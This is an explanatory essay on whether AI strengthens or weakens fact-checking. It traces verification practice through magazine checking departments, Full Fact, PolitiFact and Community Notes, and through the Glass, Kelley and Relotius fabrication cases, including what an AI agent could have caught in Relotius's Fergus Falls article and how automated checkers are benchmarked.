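# AI in fact-checking: does it strengthen verification by editors and platforms, or weaken it?

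## Who checks facts, and where AI enters the work

Fact-checking means finding out whether a factual statement is true and, if it is not, stopping or correcting it. In pre-publication checking, a publisher verifies its own article before it appears. In external fact-checking, a separate organisation publishes a verdict on a public claim by someone else, often a politician. Graves and Amazeen (2019), in *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*, date pre-publication checking as a specialised job to American magazines of the 1920s, and external fact-checking to American websites that appeared around 2000. Social platforms have since added a system in which users write corrections to one another's posts. AI is now used in all three kinds of checking, and professional fact-checkers disagree about what effect it will have.

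### Checking before publication

In 1927 The New Yorker ran a profile of the poet Edna St Vincent Millay that called her father a stevedore, when he was a schoolteacher. According to *Trust is a fragile plant* (McIntosh, 2025), the mistake led the founding editor, Harold Ross, to set up a checking department. Time, by its own account, had hired checkers earlier. Fergus McIntosh, who heads the New Yorker department today, counted thirty people in it in 2025, almost all of them full-time.

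A checker starts with a proof of the article and underlines every fact, including names and their spelling, dates, statements and quotations. In *How fact-checking and reporting mix* (Williams, 2020), a former checker tells a panel that the checker then strikes out each item with a squiggly line once it is verified. The writer hands over contacts and documents and, since the mid-1990s, notes and tapes. In a 2002 lecture, *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, Canby attributes the addition of notes and tapes to a libel suit that a psychoanalyst brought against the writer Janet Malcolm and the magazine, alleging that Malcolm had rearranged and even fabricated quotations. Malcolm won, but from then on the magazine insisted on seeing its writers' notes.

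The checker then telephones every person and organisation in the story, unless there is a good reason not to. The checker goes over the information in a quotation but never reads the quotation out, because people who dislike how they sound tend to take back what they said. Canby says the calls are needed even when the checker has the reporter's notes, because notes can be wrong. The notes also come from the same person as the article. Calling gives the magazine independent access, meaning a way to learn whether something happened without relying on the reporter. The checker also learns what a statement rests on, whether that is years of study or a third-hand rumour.

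Checkers sometimes go to great lengths to confirm a single claim. An article by John McPhee depended on a poorly supported anecdote about wartime nuclear reactors, and a checker telephoned around the United States, from Brookhaven to Los Alamos, looking for someone who could vouch for it. Moments before the deadline, the checker was on the phone asking police in Florida to find a crucial witness, who had gone to a mall. Few statements need this much work, and McIntosh attributes the department's results to persistence and numbers: "It is labour, at scale, that produces accuracy." Other magazines have worked in a similar way. In Nieman Storyboard's *How to work with fact checkers* (2025), a former intern recalls highlighting and numbering every fact and quotation, and matching each number to a document or to a person with a telephone number. Such a department can still fail, as Der Spiegel's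 did when one of its star reporters, Claas Relotius, invented much of what he wrote.

Daily newspapers seldom have the time or the staff for any of this. In *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism*, Borel, Sheikh and colleagues (2018) report that responsibility for the facts lies mostly with the reporter, while editors look for weak claims and gaps in the sourcing but do not check every line. Copy editors may check names, figures and places against written material, usually without phoning anyone. Even among the outlets that answered their survey, all of which cover science, only 34 per cent used designated checkers, and about half did not check stories taken from other outlets. In Britain, according to *Who is checking the checkers*, newspapers rely on reporters to answer for their copy and on "night lawyers", barristers who read the pages for libel.

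Printed corrections are the last resort, and they fix very few errors. Researchers have measured newspaper accuracy since the 1930s by sending published stories to the people quoted in them and asking for errors. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that these people found at least one factual error in 48 per cent of American stories and 60 per cent of Swiss ones. Some of these errors are disputable, since sources and reporters often differ over what counts as a mistake, and misquotation was among the most common complaints. But the correction rate is so low that these disagreements hardly matter. Slate reported Scott Maier's finding that ten American dailies corrected fewer than 2 per cent of their flawed articles. When 130 of the people in Maier's study asked for a correction, the papers published four, according to The Wilson Quarterly's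 *Forget the error*.

### Verdicts and notes after publication

External fact-checkers start from a claim already in circulation, such as Boris Johnson's statement, while he was British prime minister, that more people were in work than before the Covid pandemic. Full Fact, a British non-profit, describes its routine for checking such claims in *How we fact check*. Staff choose claims by how much harm they could do and how widely they have spread. They work out what the speaker meant, including any unspoken assumption, and ask the speaker for the source unless it is obvious. They gather public evidence, aiming for at least two sources on the central point, and consult experts where needed. A second researcher reviews the article before publication.

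Official figures showed that Johnson's claim was false. More people were on company payrolls, but the number of self-employed had fallen, and so had the total in paid work. Checkers could establish this from the record, meaning the documents, images and databases they can consult without speaking to anyone or going anywhere. Getting the error corrected was harder. The Freelance's *Correcting the record* reports that Full Fact wrote to Johnson, as did the heads of two statistics bodies. Johnson then admitted the error to a committee of MPs and told them that a correction was on its way, but none had appeared when the article was written.

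Full Fact leaves readers to weigh the evidence, while some other organisations give each claim a rating. At PolitiFact, an American outlet with a six-step scale, the reporter proposes a rating and three editors vote on it, with two votes needed to decide, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*. The editors also consider how they handled similar statements in the past. In 2026 PolitiFact gave a rating of False to Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s statement that the United States had the highest Covid death rate of any nation. The reason was that the country had the most reported deaths in total, but Peru had the most per head, according to the summary in Media Bias/Fact Check's *MBFC’s Daily Vetted Fact Checks for 08/10/2026* (2026).

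On the social platform X, contributors to the Community Notes system write short corrections and rate each other's. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site, describes a note on a White House post claiming that the president's poll numbers were the highest of his political career. Contributors wrote that the post cited no source and that his numbers were falling, and they linked to several articles on the polls. The note appeared directly under the post, and no politician had to approve it. Most false posts never get a public note. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found before the November 2026 midterm elections that X's notes had missed 93.1 per cent of the false election claims it examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study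 says* (2026). Meta runs a similar scheme on Instagram, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

### The AI terms

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, with no list of the documents it came from, so on its own it cannot look up where it got a fact.

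A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a language model produces. It reads as fluently as accurate text, so readers can't recognize it from the wording alone.

With web retrieval, software searches the internet and gives the model the pages it finds, and the model writes its answer from them. The reader gets links to follow. The answer can still be wrong if the pages are wrong or the model misreports them.

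An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal in steps. It might run a search, open a document or do a calculation, then choose its next step based on the result. A person may check its work only at the end.

### Where AI enters

The earliest use of AI is finding claims to check. Full Fact's software monitors live television, online news and social media and picks out checkable claims. It compares them with Full Fact's earlier checks and official statistics, then passes them to a journalist. Shashank Chouhan, an editor for the BBC's Indian-language services, described this process in a talk that Gupta reports in *From Norway to India*. The system suits claims like Johnson's about employment, which politicians repeat and which can be tested against public figures.

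AI also helps in the search for evidence. Faktisk Verifiserbar, a Norwegian cooperative that checks material from war zones, uses a commercial service that works out where a photograph was taken by matching its features to geographic databases. With university researchers, it has built a program that identifies tanks and artillery in images. Its reporters still do part of the work themselves. They exposed a false story about an American missile interception in Iran by combining image searches and satellite maps with their own inquiries.

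Some organisations have begun to let AI draft the verdict. Factly, a fact-checking company in Hyderabad, has been developing a chatbot that answers questions only from Factly's own published work. Chouhan saw "very little chance of hallucination" because of this restriction. This is optimistic, since a model can misstate a document it has been given, and Chouhan gave no error rate. The restriction also means the chatbot can pass on verdicts Factly's staff have reached but cannot check anything new. X now allows automated accounts to propose Community Notes, which human contributors then rate.

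Before publication, a newsroom can give a model the draft together with the writer's documents and transcripts and ask which of the draft's statements that material doesn't support. This takes minutes and covers the underlining and striking out in The New Yorker's routine, but not the phone calls.

A model can also write the article. Of the uses listed, this one most affects newspapers without fact-checkers, because they rely on the reporter's word. If a model wrote the draft, there is no reporter to ask how they know a claim is true, and nobody is responsible for the article's accuracy unless an editor accepts that responsibility.

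### Strengthening and hollowing out

People who expect AI to strengthen fact-checking point first to the shortage of checkers. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects across 116 countries. Full Fact cannot promise to check every claim that people send in. Newspapers leave nearly all of their errors uncorrected, and most false posts carry no note correcting them. Supporters argue that a tool that reads every draft, or every speech as the speaker gives it, would cheaply check statements that nobody checks now. Chouhan also expects well-trained AI to become more accurate than the human eye, and thinks it already is in some respects.

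McIntosh wrote in 2025 that chatbots looked like "a shortcut to nowhere, at least for now" because they lacked sourcing and tended to hallucinate. The sourcing complaint is now out of date, since chatbots with web retrieval cite sources. The remaining worry is that a check can look complete when it isn't. A model that compares a draft with the writer's own file can tick every item even if the file is wrong, and an editor under pressure may take that as a reason to skip calling sources.

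The two camps overlap a good deal. Chouhan wants AI to do the first filtering but not to replace human checkers. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that panellists at the profession's annual conference in June 2026 agreed that AI could rescue their workflow and also get in the way of finding the truth. Much of the disagreement is about what an AI check replaces. It adds scrutiny to a news story that would otherwise get one quick read from an editor, but it may weaken verification at a magazine that stops checking by telephone because the software found nothing. Many publishers are already cutting staff, which makes dropping those calls tempting.

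Whether AI strengthens or weakens fact-checking is an empirical question, provided the definitions of those words don't assume the answer. AI strengthens checking at a newsroom, fact-checking organisation or platform if people and machines together let through a smaller share of false statements than before (the miss rate) without wrongly flagging a larger share of true ones (the false alarm rate). A false statement that nobody checked counts as a miss, so a tool can strengthen checking just by widening coverage.

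Hollowing out means that an institution keeps the outward form of checking, such as a department, a rating or a line telling readers that someone has verified the article, while less independent checking takes place. Checking is independent when the checker, human or machine, consults something that the author of the statement did not supply. An AI agent that finds a court file the reporter never saw is checking independently, but a person who only compares the draft with the reporter's notebook is not. A smaller staff or fewer telephone calls would therefore not be enough to prove hollowing out, because other independent checks might have replaced them. To find out, one could sample articles from before and after a newsroom adopted AI and record, for each statement, what anyone had consulted beyond the writer's own file.

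AI could both strengthen and weaken verification in the same newsroom. Software that compares drafts with transcripts should catch common errors such as misspelled names and garbled quotations, but an editor who trusts it makes fewer of the calls that might expose an invented person. Because invented people are rare, the overall miss rate would improve even if more of them got through, so ordinary errors and inventions need to be counted separately.

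## Finding errors and finding fabrications

Checking routines mostly assume an honest reporter, who is glad to have a misspelled name caught. A reporter who has invented a person will try to keep the checker from noticing, and usually knows where the checker will look. Stephen Glass at The New Republic, Jack Kelley at USA Today and Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel exploited the assumption of honesty for years. Investigators later reviewed their work, so it is possible to see what their checkers had and what they would have needed to catch the fabrications.

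### What a check can test

Suppose a reporter writes that a town's mayor said over breakfast on Tuesday that the library would have to close. A checker can test three different things about this sentence.

A consistency check compares a draft with itself or with the reporter's notes. It can show that a mayor's name changes partway through, or that the date given for a Tuesday breakfast wasn't a Tuesday. But if the reporter made up the breakfast, it will be in the notes too, so the comparison won't reveal the fabrication.

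A record check compares the text with the record. The town should have a library and a mayor of that name, and the council's accounts should show that it is short of money.

In an event check, a fact-checker tries to establish whether the breakfast took place and whether the mayor said those words. Documents seldom settle this, so someone has to ask the mayor or another person who was at the table, which requires independent access to them.

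A record check can sometimes refute an event, for example if a video places the mayor in another city that morning. It can hardly ever confirm one, because everything on record about the mayor, the library and the budget would be just as true if the breakfast had never happened. A fabricator who gets the documented facts right will therefore pass consistency and record checks, however many are made. The New Yorker's telephone calls are event checks, which none of the three publications discussed here made routinely.

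### Stephen Glass at The New Republic

In May 1998 The New Republic, a political magazine in Washington, published "Hack Heaven," a story that Stephen Glass, a 25-year-old associate editor, had entirely made up. Glass wrote that a 15-year-old hacker, Ian Restil, had broken into the databases of a California software company called Jukt Micronics and posted every employee's salary on its website next to pictures of naked women. In his story, the company then hired the boy, who had an agent, to protect its systems, and 21 state legislatures were considering a law against such deals.

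The magazine did check the article. Poynter, a journalism institute that interviewed many of the people involved 25 years later, reports that the checker was Jason Zengerle, a young colleague of Glass's. When a writer's notes were the source for a passage, the magazine assumed that the writer had done the reporting. Glass also forged supporting material, including business cards, newsletters and a website for Jukt Micronics. Checking the article against these only compared Glass's claims with his own forgeries, so what looked like a record check was another consistency check. Glass knew the routine because his previous job at the magazine had in effect been fact-checker, as Robertson (1998) points out in *Shattered Glass at The New Republic*.

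Zengerle told Poynter that catching Glass would have meant accusing him of fraud, which is hard to do to one of ten or fifteen colleagues. The editor, Charles Lane, thought confirmation bias had helped Glass, since many of his stories matched what the staff already believed, for instance that young Republicans behaved badly.

Adam Penenberg, who covered technology for Forbes Digital Tool, the website of Forbes magazine, uncovered the fabrication when he and his editor tried to follow up the article. He had at first assumed that Glass had beaten him to a good story. He emailed hackers he knew, but none had heard of the people or the conference that Glass described. He searched the web for Jukt Micronics and found nothing. He then tried a software trade association, California's tax board, the office where companies register in the state, and the telephone listings for all 15 of its area codes.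 His colleagues asked police, newspapers and radio stations in Las Vegas about anti-hacker radio announcements that Glass had mentioned, and asked the Justice Department and the FBI about two investigation centres. None of these sources could confirm any part of Glass's account.

Penenberg took his questions to Lane, who investigated and found that the phone number Glass had given for the company was his brother's mobile. Lane dismissed Glass on 8 May, and Forbes published its story two days later, less than a week after Penenberg first read "Hack Heaven". Glass turned out to have fabricated at least 36 articles for the magazine.

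In *lies, damned lies, and fiction*, his account of the affair, Penenberg (1998) remarked on how hard it is to prove that someone does not exist. A simple calculation shows why he needed so many searches. Suppose that one in a thousand people quoted in the press is invented, and that nine in ten real private individuals have left no trace a checker could find. Finding no trace of such a person then raises the probability of invention only from 0.1 to about 0.11 per cent. Companies leave more traces. If one real company in a hundred is missing from a given register, a company's absence raises the probability from the same 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. If it is also missing from a second register, and the two searches fail independently, the probability rises to about 91 per cent. In practice the searches are never quite independent, since a misspelled name would defeat both.

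Lane said afterwards, "Fact-checking is not a defense against a systematic deception of this kind." That was true of the checking his magazine did. But Penenberg mostly checked records, which a checker with a telephone could have done in a few hours before publication. Glass had invented a company, and companies have to register and pay tax. Penenberg also told Robertson that, for a phrase like "a big-time California software firm", his own website would have asked which city the firm was in and whether it was public or private.

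### Jack Kelley at USA Today

Jack Kelley joined USA Today shortly before its first issue in 1982 and became its most prominent foreign correspondent. His editors nominated him for a Pulitzer Prize five times. In July 1999 he reported from Belgrade that he had examined a notebook containing a Yugoslav army order to "cleanse" a village in Kosovo. In March 2000 he described Cubans drowning as they tried to reach Florida by boat, and in August 2001 he wrote that he had seen a suicide bomber walk into a Jerusalem pizza restaurant.

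Like most daily newspapers, USA Today relied on its reporters' word and its editors' judgement. For the Cuban story, the editors also had Kelley's photograph of a woman who, he said, had died at sea. She was a hotel worker who had neither fled nor died, and a colleague of Kelley's found her four years later, according to Morrison in *Ex-USA TODAY reporter faked major stories*, the newspaper's own report on the case. The man Kelley described in Jerusalem could not have been the bomber.

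Some of Kelley's colleagues had long doubted him. Matthew Fisher, a Canadian correspondent and friend, once took a call in Moscow in which Kelley said that the Chechen mafia was about to kill him. Fisher says this never rang true, because in Russia people the mafia wants dead are dead (Rosen, 2004, *Who Knows Jack?*). But suspicion of this kind also produces false alarms. Kelley's report in September 2001 that American special forces were already inside Afghanistan met with similar disbelief, and other news organisations later confirmed it (Rosen, 2004, *The Rise and Fall of Jack Kelley*).

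The doubts led to an inquiry only after another scandal. In May 2003 Jayson Blair resigned from The New York Times after editors caught him plagiarising, and USA Today asked its own staff for concerns about accuracy. Someone had just sent an anonymous letter about Kelley. Editors pressed him for a source who could confirm the Belgrade story, and in September he produced a translator who, he said, had helped him report it. The editors discovered that the translator, who had worked for Kelley on other occasions, was only pretending to have been there, and Kelley resigned in January 2004.

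A larger team went through more than 720 of Kelley's stories, overseen by three editors from outside the newspaper. At least two people read each story. The team judged a story fabricated only if expense reports, telephone records, official documents or witnesses clearly contradicted it and Kelley could not explain the contradiction. By that standard, he had made up substantial parts of at least eight major stories. His company laptop held scripts telling at least three people what to say when USA Today reporters phoned to verify his work. Two were translators, and a third was a Jerusalem businessman whom Kelley had presented as an Israeli undercover agent. Throughout about 20 hours of interviews, Kelley insisted that he had done nothing wrong.

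The scripts show that a checker who calls a number supplied by the reporter, and speaks to someone the reporter has briefed, is still getting the reporter's version and does not have independent access. Even The New Yorker's checking routine begins with a list of contacts from the writer. It protects against a fabricator like Kelley only if the checker finds the witness another way, such as through a company switchboard, or speaks to people who are not on the list.

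Much of the evidence that undid Kelley came from records that other people had made for other purposes, such as hotel and telephone bills. Accounts departments are an underrated source of such records, and invoices have since exposed invented freelance writers as well. USA Today had held Kelley's expense reports for years and could have compared a few of them with his articles at any time. Nobody did, which the outside editors blamed on laxity, fear and a star system, according to UPI's *USA Today reports its failings in scandal* (2004). In WNYC Studios' *Enablers in Chief*, Mark Memmott of USA Today says tighter rules on anonymous sources would not have caught Kelley, because he made things up.

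### Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel

Unlike either American publication, the German news weekly Der Spiegel had possibly the largest fact-checking department in the world. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019) puts it at 60 full-time staff. Relotius nevertheless published about 60 articles in the magazine and on its website between 2014 and 2018, and won around 40 prizes over his career. Brigitte Fehrle, who helped to investigate the articles, wrote that almost all of them were incorrect or completely falsified.

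The fullest account of the case is *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the final report of the commission that Der Spiegel set up. Two of the commission's three members worked for the magazine, and Relotius refused through his lawyer to speak to the commission, so the report gives only the newsroom's side, though it is still very critical of the newsroom.

The story that exposed Relotius was "Jaeger's Border", in November 2018. The Society section, which produced the magazine's long narrative reports, wanted a story about Central American migrants travelling to the United States and an American militia that hunted them. Juan Moreno, a freelancer, covered the migrants in Mexico, and Relotius covered the militia. An email planning the story described the sort of characters they were to find, including a Trump voter who was looking forward to the migrants' arrival. Relotius's character matched that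 description. He was a militiaman called Jaeger, with German ancestors, tattooed hands and a daughter whom Latinos had got addicted to drugs.

Moreno was at first impressed, because he knew a photographer who had worked in the area for 20 years without getting such access. Then he saw the page layout with its pictures and spent a night searching American media. He found, from published records alone, that The New York Times had identified the man Relotius called Jaeger as Chris Maloof, that the picture dated from 2016, and that an American journalist who had infiltrated a militia had published code names much like those in Relotius's text.

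Moreno sent what he had to the checker responsible, asking him to keep it confidential. The checker rang the next day and said, by both men's accounts, that he was there for ordinary verification and otherwise had to believe the author. On 16 November Moreno told the head of the section, Matthias Geyer, that Relotius had falsified his part of the story. Geyer replied, as he remembers it, that Moreno was executing either a colleague or himself. Two days later Moreno sent his evidence in writing, including a link to Maloof's Instagram profile.

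The commission concluded that a message to Maloof or a call to the photographer would have been enough at that point to expose Relotius. Geyer instead passed Moreno's email to Relotius and asked for a written answer. Relotius was about to go on holiday, so Geyer and Ullrich Fichtner, who was due to become one of the chief editors, put the matter off until December. On 30 November the magazine published a cover story on the climate with passages by Relotius, supposedly reported from the Pacific island state of Kiribati, where he had never been.

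On the same day Moreno, who was in the United States on another assignment, drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to Arizona. He showed a photograph of Relotius to Tim Foley, who led the militia in the story under the name Nailer. Foley did not recognise him and rebutted the article point by point on video. A few days later Maloof told Moreno the same and held the backs of his hands up to the camera. They did not have the tattoos Relotius had described.

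When Geyer and Fichtner showed Relotius the videos, he produced an email from Foley's wife on his phone. She had written to complain that he had never visited, but Relotius had altered her message so that it appeared to prove he had. Fichtner found the email convincing enough to doubt the videos. To demonstrate that emails could be faked, a friend of Moreno's set up an account one digit away from the supposed address of another militiaman. The friend used it to send the magazine a message confirming everything Relotius had said and adding that the militia had killed three Mexicans that day. Moreno also suggested searching Relotius's mailbox for the original of the wife's email. On 13 December staff opened the account and found it, and Relotius confessed.

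### Why the checkers missed it

The commission puts the department's size at about 80, of whom about 50 verified texts, but only one checker handled Relotius's work. Elsewhere at the magazine, checkers specialized by subject. The Society section had kept its own checker since 2001, when Der Spiegel absorbed the staff of a reportage magazine that had closed. With a half-time assistant, he covered every subject and region. According to colleagues, he seldom asked the specialists for help, and the manuscripts he checked were strikingly "white", meaning that they carried few corrections.

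The rules were also looser for reportage than for news, particularly for descriptions of places and social settings, which made up much of what Relotius invented. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a spokesman had told The Wall Street Journal that the process "does not include contacting any subjects of articles". The magazine had therefore ruled out event checks and relaxed its record checks in the section where fabrication was easiest.

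Relotius drew the checkers' attention to minor points that he said he was unsure of, and told them not to bother with others because he had them from the local police. When a claim could not be looked up or sources contradicted it, he said that he had seen it himself or had read it in files on the spot. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he registered email addresses and Facebook accounts for people who did not exist, and said that he had forgotten or lost recordings. The commission documented his attempts to keep six articles off the website or out of the magazine's English edition. Most of the people he wrote about lived abroad and could not read German, so a translation would have let those best able to spot falsehoods read the articles.

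The commission named five factors: reportage itself, a form that may be particularly open to fabrication; pressure to win prizes; the Society section's separate position, which shut out criticism from the rest of the magazine; failures in the checking department; and a weak culture of dealing with mistakes. It found no sign that anyone had known about the fabrications or covered them up.

It also found three clear warnings that should have reached his superiors. In 2015 a reader used a plain Google search to find errors in one of Relotius's short pieces, about a woman who had kept a First World War grenade as a vase. The editor-in-chief's office forwarded the reader's email to Geyer, and nobody answered it. The third warning came from Moreno.

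The other warning came in 2017 and is the most instructive, because the people who gave it had independent access. A crew from the magazine's own television company went to Iraq to film a boy called Nadim, whom Relotius had portrayed as one of two brothers sent out as suicide bombers. They found him, but his name was Mahmud, he was in a different prison, and he was apparently not the other boy's brother. Relotius came to the editing room and explained away the discrepancies, and the film-maker changed the boy's name to Nadim at Relotius's request. The crew did not pursue it, partly because they assumed the checking department had verified the article.

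### Were the fabrications catchable?

Lucas Graves, then at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, told The Washington Post (in an article reprinted by the Bangor Daily News) that checks at Der Spiegel and other high-output publications can find misspellings and inaccuracies but are not designed to catch deliberate fabrication. Checkers often have no time to speak to sources again. Graves thought it made little sense to rebuild the whole process around fabrication because it is so rare. He suggested routinely calling some sources after publication, because research shows that few people complain on their own initiative.

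Steffen Klusmann, the incoming editor-in-chief, went further and said that most likely no one could have discovered the fraud, according to Hudson Institute's *How America's Scornful Elites Helped One of the Worst Media Liars Ever*. But Moreno did discover it, and the commission judged that each of the three clear warnings could have stopped Relotius, at least in theory.

In *Germany's leading magazine published falsehoods about American life*, James Kirchick, an American journalist who once worked at Der Spiegel on a fellowship, thinks the fabrications should have been easy to catch. His example is Relotius's March 2017 article about Fergus Falls, a Minnesota town that had voted for Donald Trump. Relotius gave Trump's share of the vote as 70.4 per cent when it was 62.6. Kirchick also mentions an article about a prisoner at Guantánamo, where the American government keeps careful records,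 and one about a woman who travelled the country to watch executions, whom a checker could have tried to contact to confirm that she existed. He blames the failure to check on editors' and readers' prejudices about America.

Graves and Kirchick are both right. The department was not looking for fraud, but it also missed many of the errors it was supposed to find. Its own management concluded in January 2019 that very careful work, with some basic scepticism towards Relotius, could have uncovered the forgeries. But each error looked like carelessness on its own. In the grenade story, the woman and the vase were real, and Relotius had copied mistakes from British newspapers, as a lazy but honest reporter might have done. Only the total would have looked suspicious, and nobody was counting errors by author.

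The argument from rarity is weaker than it looks because it rests on known cases, and most checks would not have uncovered them. David Simon, a former Baltimore Sun reporter and the creator of the television series The Wire, told Poynter that anyone who had worked at a large newspaper knew a colleague who "cooked his quotes". That is only his impression, but the Spiegel commission, which was mainly investigating Relotius, also found two seriously falsified articles by another writer, and several by other reporters that changed the order of events or the setting to suit the story.

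The commission's proposals address both problems. Reporters should document their research completely, including photographs and contact details of the people and proof that they visited the places. Specialist checkers should handle the Society section's articles, as they already did by then. Checkers should tell section heads about writers who have trouble with accuracy, and writers should never investigate complaints about their own articles. Each week one article, chosen by random page number, should get extended verification, in which the checker also asks for notes, recordings and the telephone numbers of interviewees, interpreters and drivers. Another random article should go into print unchecked, so that writers do not rely on the department.

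The random draw would work mainly as a deterrent. If an issue has 120 pages and a reportage fills six, each reportage has a one-in-twenty chance of selection. A writer who published sixty of them would have about a 5 per cent chance of never being picked. A writer who was picked could still do what Kelley did and supply telephone numbers for people who would back up the story. Three years later Fehrle reported in *The Relotius Scandal* that the magazine had adopted stricter rules and set up an office for complaints. She thought a second Relotius was practically impossible if people kept to the rules, though a pessimist would say only that faking had become much harder. The pessimist's view seems safer. Der Spiegel has since added an AI tool to its checking, which raises the question of how much of Relotius's fabrication software could have caught.

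### An AI agent and the Fergus Falls article

Fergus Falls is a good test because the truth is known in detail. Relotius spent more than five weeks in the town, found no story and made one up. Two residents, Michele Anderson and Jake Krohn, spent about a year checking it and published a list of eleven of his falsehoods in December 2018. MPR News' *German reporter messes with Fergus Falls, now he's out of a job* (2018) covers many of them.

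The third column below is a judgement about what a checker in March 2017 would have found with an AI agent of today's quality. The agent could have searched the web as it was then, opened databases and looked at maps and photographs, but could not have contacted anyone. Running the experiment on today's web would prove nothing, because the agent would find the exposure of the article at once. The judgement draws on what residents and reporters established afterwards.

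| What Relotius wrote | What the agent could consult | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 70.4 per cent of the town's voters chose Trump | Election results | Refuted |
| Neil Becker works in the local coal mine | Mining and geological records | Mine refuted, man doubtful |
| A gloomy forest near the town | Satellite images | Refuted |
| The cinema is still showing *American Sniper* | Old film listings | Refuted, if the listings survive |
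| The welcome sign calls the town the "home of damn good folks" | Street-level photographs | Probably refuted |
| The library used to be a kindergarten | Local newspapers and histories | Probably refuted |
| A second sign read "Mexicans Keep Out" | Photographs, local news | Doubtful |
| The city administrator has never seen the ocean | Any public photographs of him | Doubtful |
| Pupils drew pictures of Trump as their role model | Nothing | Needs a call to the school |
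| The pizza restaurant held a Super Bowl party | Probably nothing | Needs a call to the restaurant |
| The administrator wore a pistol at work and praised Trump | Probably nothing | Needs a call to him |

The coal mine is the clearest case. Freethought Blogs' *Der Spiegel and an egregious failure of journalistic responsibility* (2018) quotes a statement that the state has little or no coal and no history of mining it. The forest is almost as clear a case, since prairie surrounds the town, according to a New York Times article preserved by News Sniffer. An agent could have found this evidence in minutes, and it goes well beyond what the magazine's checker found.

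The sign is harder to check, although it opened the article and did the most damage. Relotius wrote that it had stood at the edge of town until a few days earlier, and had the administrator say that he had not seen it himself, so no photograph from another week could refute it. Anderson pointed out that such a sign would have caused a lot of talk in the town, so a lack of coverage in the local newspaper would be some evidence against it, but not enough to accuse a colleague. Relotius used the same device elsewhere. Klaus Brinkbäumer, the editor-in-chief at the time, told the commission that he had doubted two of the articles but let the doubts go because Relotius had raised them in the text.

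The agent could do nothing with the bottom rows of the table, which contain the most defamatory material. Relotius had the age and schooling of the administrator, Andrew Bremseth, right, so a record check would have confirmed those details. But Bremseth was living with his partner and had been to the ocean many times, and he could have told the magazine so. DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star* quotes two community leaders from the town as saying "a call would have sufficed." An agent with permission to send email could also have contacted Bremseth, using the address on the city's website. His reply would have been an event check in the full sense, because Relotius would have had no hand in it.

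It is unclear what the magazine would have done with the agent's results. Half a dozen refuted details in one article ought to make an editor wonder whether the reporter had looked at the town at all. But an editor in a hurry might correct the vote to 62.6 per cent, cut the mine and the forest, and print the rest. The article would then have been more accurate, and its remaining invented parts more believable. Relotius already used the human checkers in a somewhat similar way when he asked them to look up points he was unsure of.

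A more careful forger would have run the agent first and deleted whatever it could refute, including the vote, the mine, the film and anything else large, permanent or official. He would also have avoided naming a city administrator with a public email address and a reputation to defend. That would leave private conversations with people who give only a first name, small incidents that nobody photographed, and objects that have since disappeared, preferably in a place where nobody reads the reporter's language. An agent that checks only the record would find nothing wrong with such an article.

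Leaving out such details would also make the article thinner. Relotius's editors admired the Fergus Falls piece for its precision, and they would have found less to admire in a version with no surnames or workplaces. An editor can ask for missing details with the questions Penenberg said his website would have asked about the software firm: which city, what kind of company, and who else was in the room. A forger who answers gives the checker something to look up or someone to call, but a forger can also decline by saying the source is frightened, as an honest reporter's source sometimes is.

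## What AI checkers get right and wrong

AI tools now check many real claims, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do it. In tests published in 2026, the share of faulty answers ranged from about 7 per cent to more than a third. The tests count different things, and some kinds of claim are much easier to check than others.

### The steps of an automated check

*Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021), a survey, divides the work into identifying claims worth checking, finding earlier fact-checks of the same claim, retrieving evidence and reaching a verdict. Chatbots add a written explanation. Early research addressed parts of this process. *VEX-Bench* (2026) cites ClaimBuster, a 2017 program for detecting claims worth checking, and the FEVER workshops on extracting evidence and verifying claims. A current language model can do all of these tasks, and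 an agent can search again if the first search finds too little.

A sentence often contains several claims, and the software has to separate them before it can look anything up. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, researchers told a model to break each summary into the simplest factual claims that made sense on their own, and to leave out any statement with several plausible readings. Leaving out ambiguous statements suits researchers who need clean data, but a newsroom that did the same would never check its vaguest sentences.

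Splitting can also lose the part that matters. In the sentence about the mayor who said over breakfast that the library would have to close, a tool might extract only the claim that the library will close, confirm it from the council's accounts and mark the sentence as supported, even though the reporter invented the breakfast. AI tools also struggle with satire and sarcasm, according to Chouhan, the BBC editor whose talk Gupta reports.

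Next, the tool compares each claim with earlier fact-checks. False claims come back for years, so this saves a lot of work, and it also seems to make verdicts more accurate. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers tested models on false narratives that had little credible coverage. The models rejected 93 per cent of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 per cent of the others, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Fact-checkers may prefer claims that are easy to refute, in which case the gap overstates how much their work helps the models. Matching goes wrong when two claims look alike but differ in date or place. The verdict on Boris Johnson's employment claim was right for the figures of the time, but the same words could become true when new figures are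 released. A tool that matched only the wording would still call them false.

If nobody has checked the claim before, the tool has to find evidence itself. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested this on real claims combining a picture with text. A verdict counted as correct only if the system had also found good enough evidence. The winning system scored 0.5455, which means that it got a little over half of the claims right for adequate reasons. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), by the team that came third, breaks down the scores and suggests that working out what to ask was easier than finding evidence. The team's questions were nearly as good as the winner's, at 0.81 against 0.89, but its evidence scored only 0.33 against 0.54, and its verdicts 0.35 against 0.55. These scores date from February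 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

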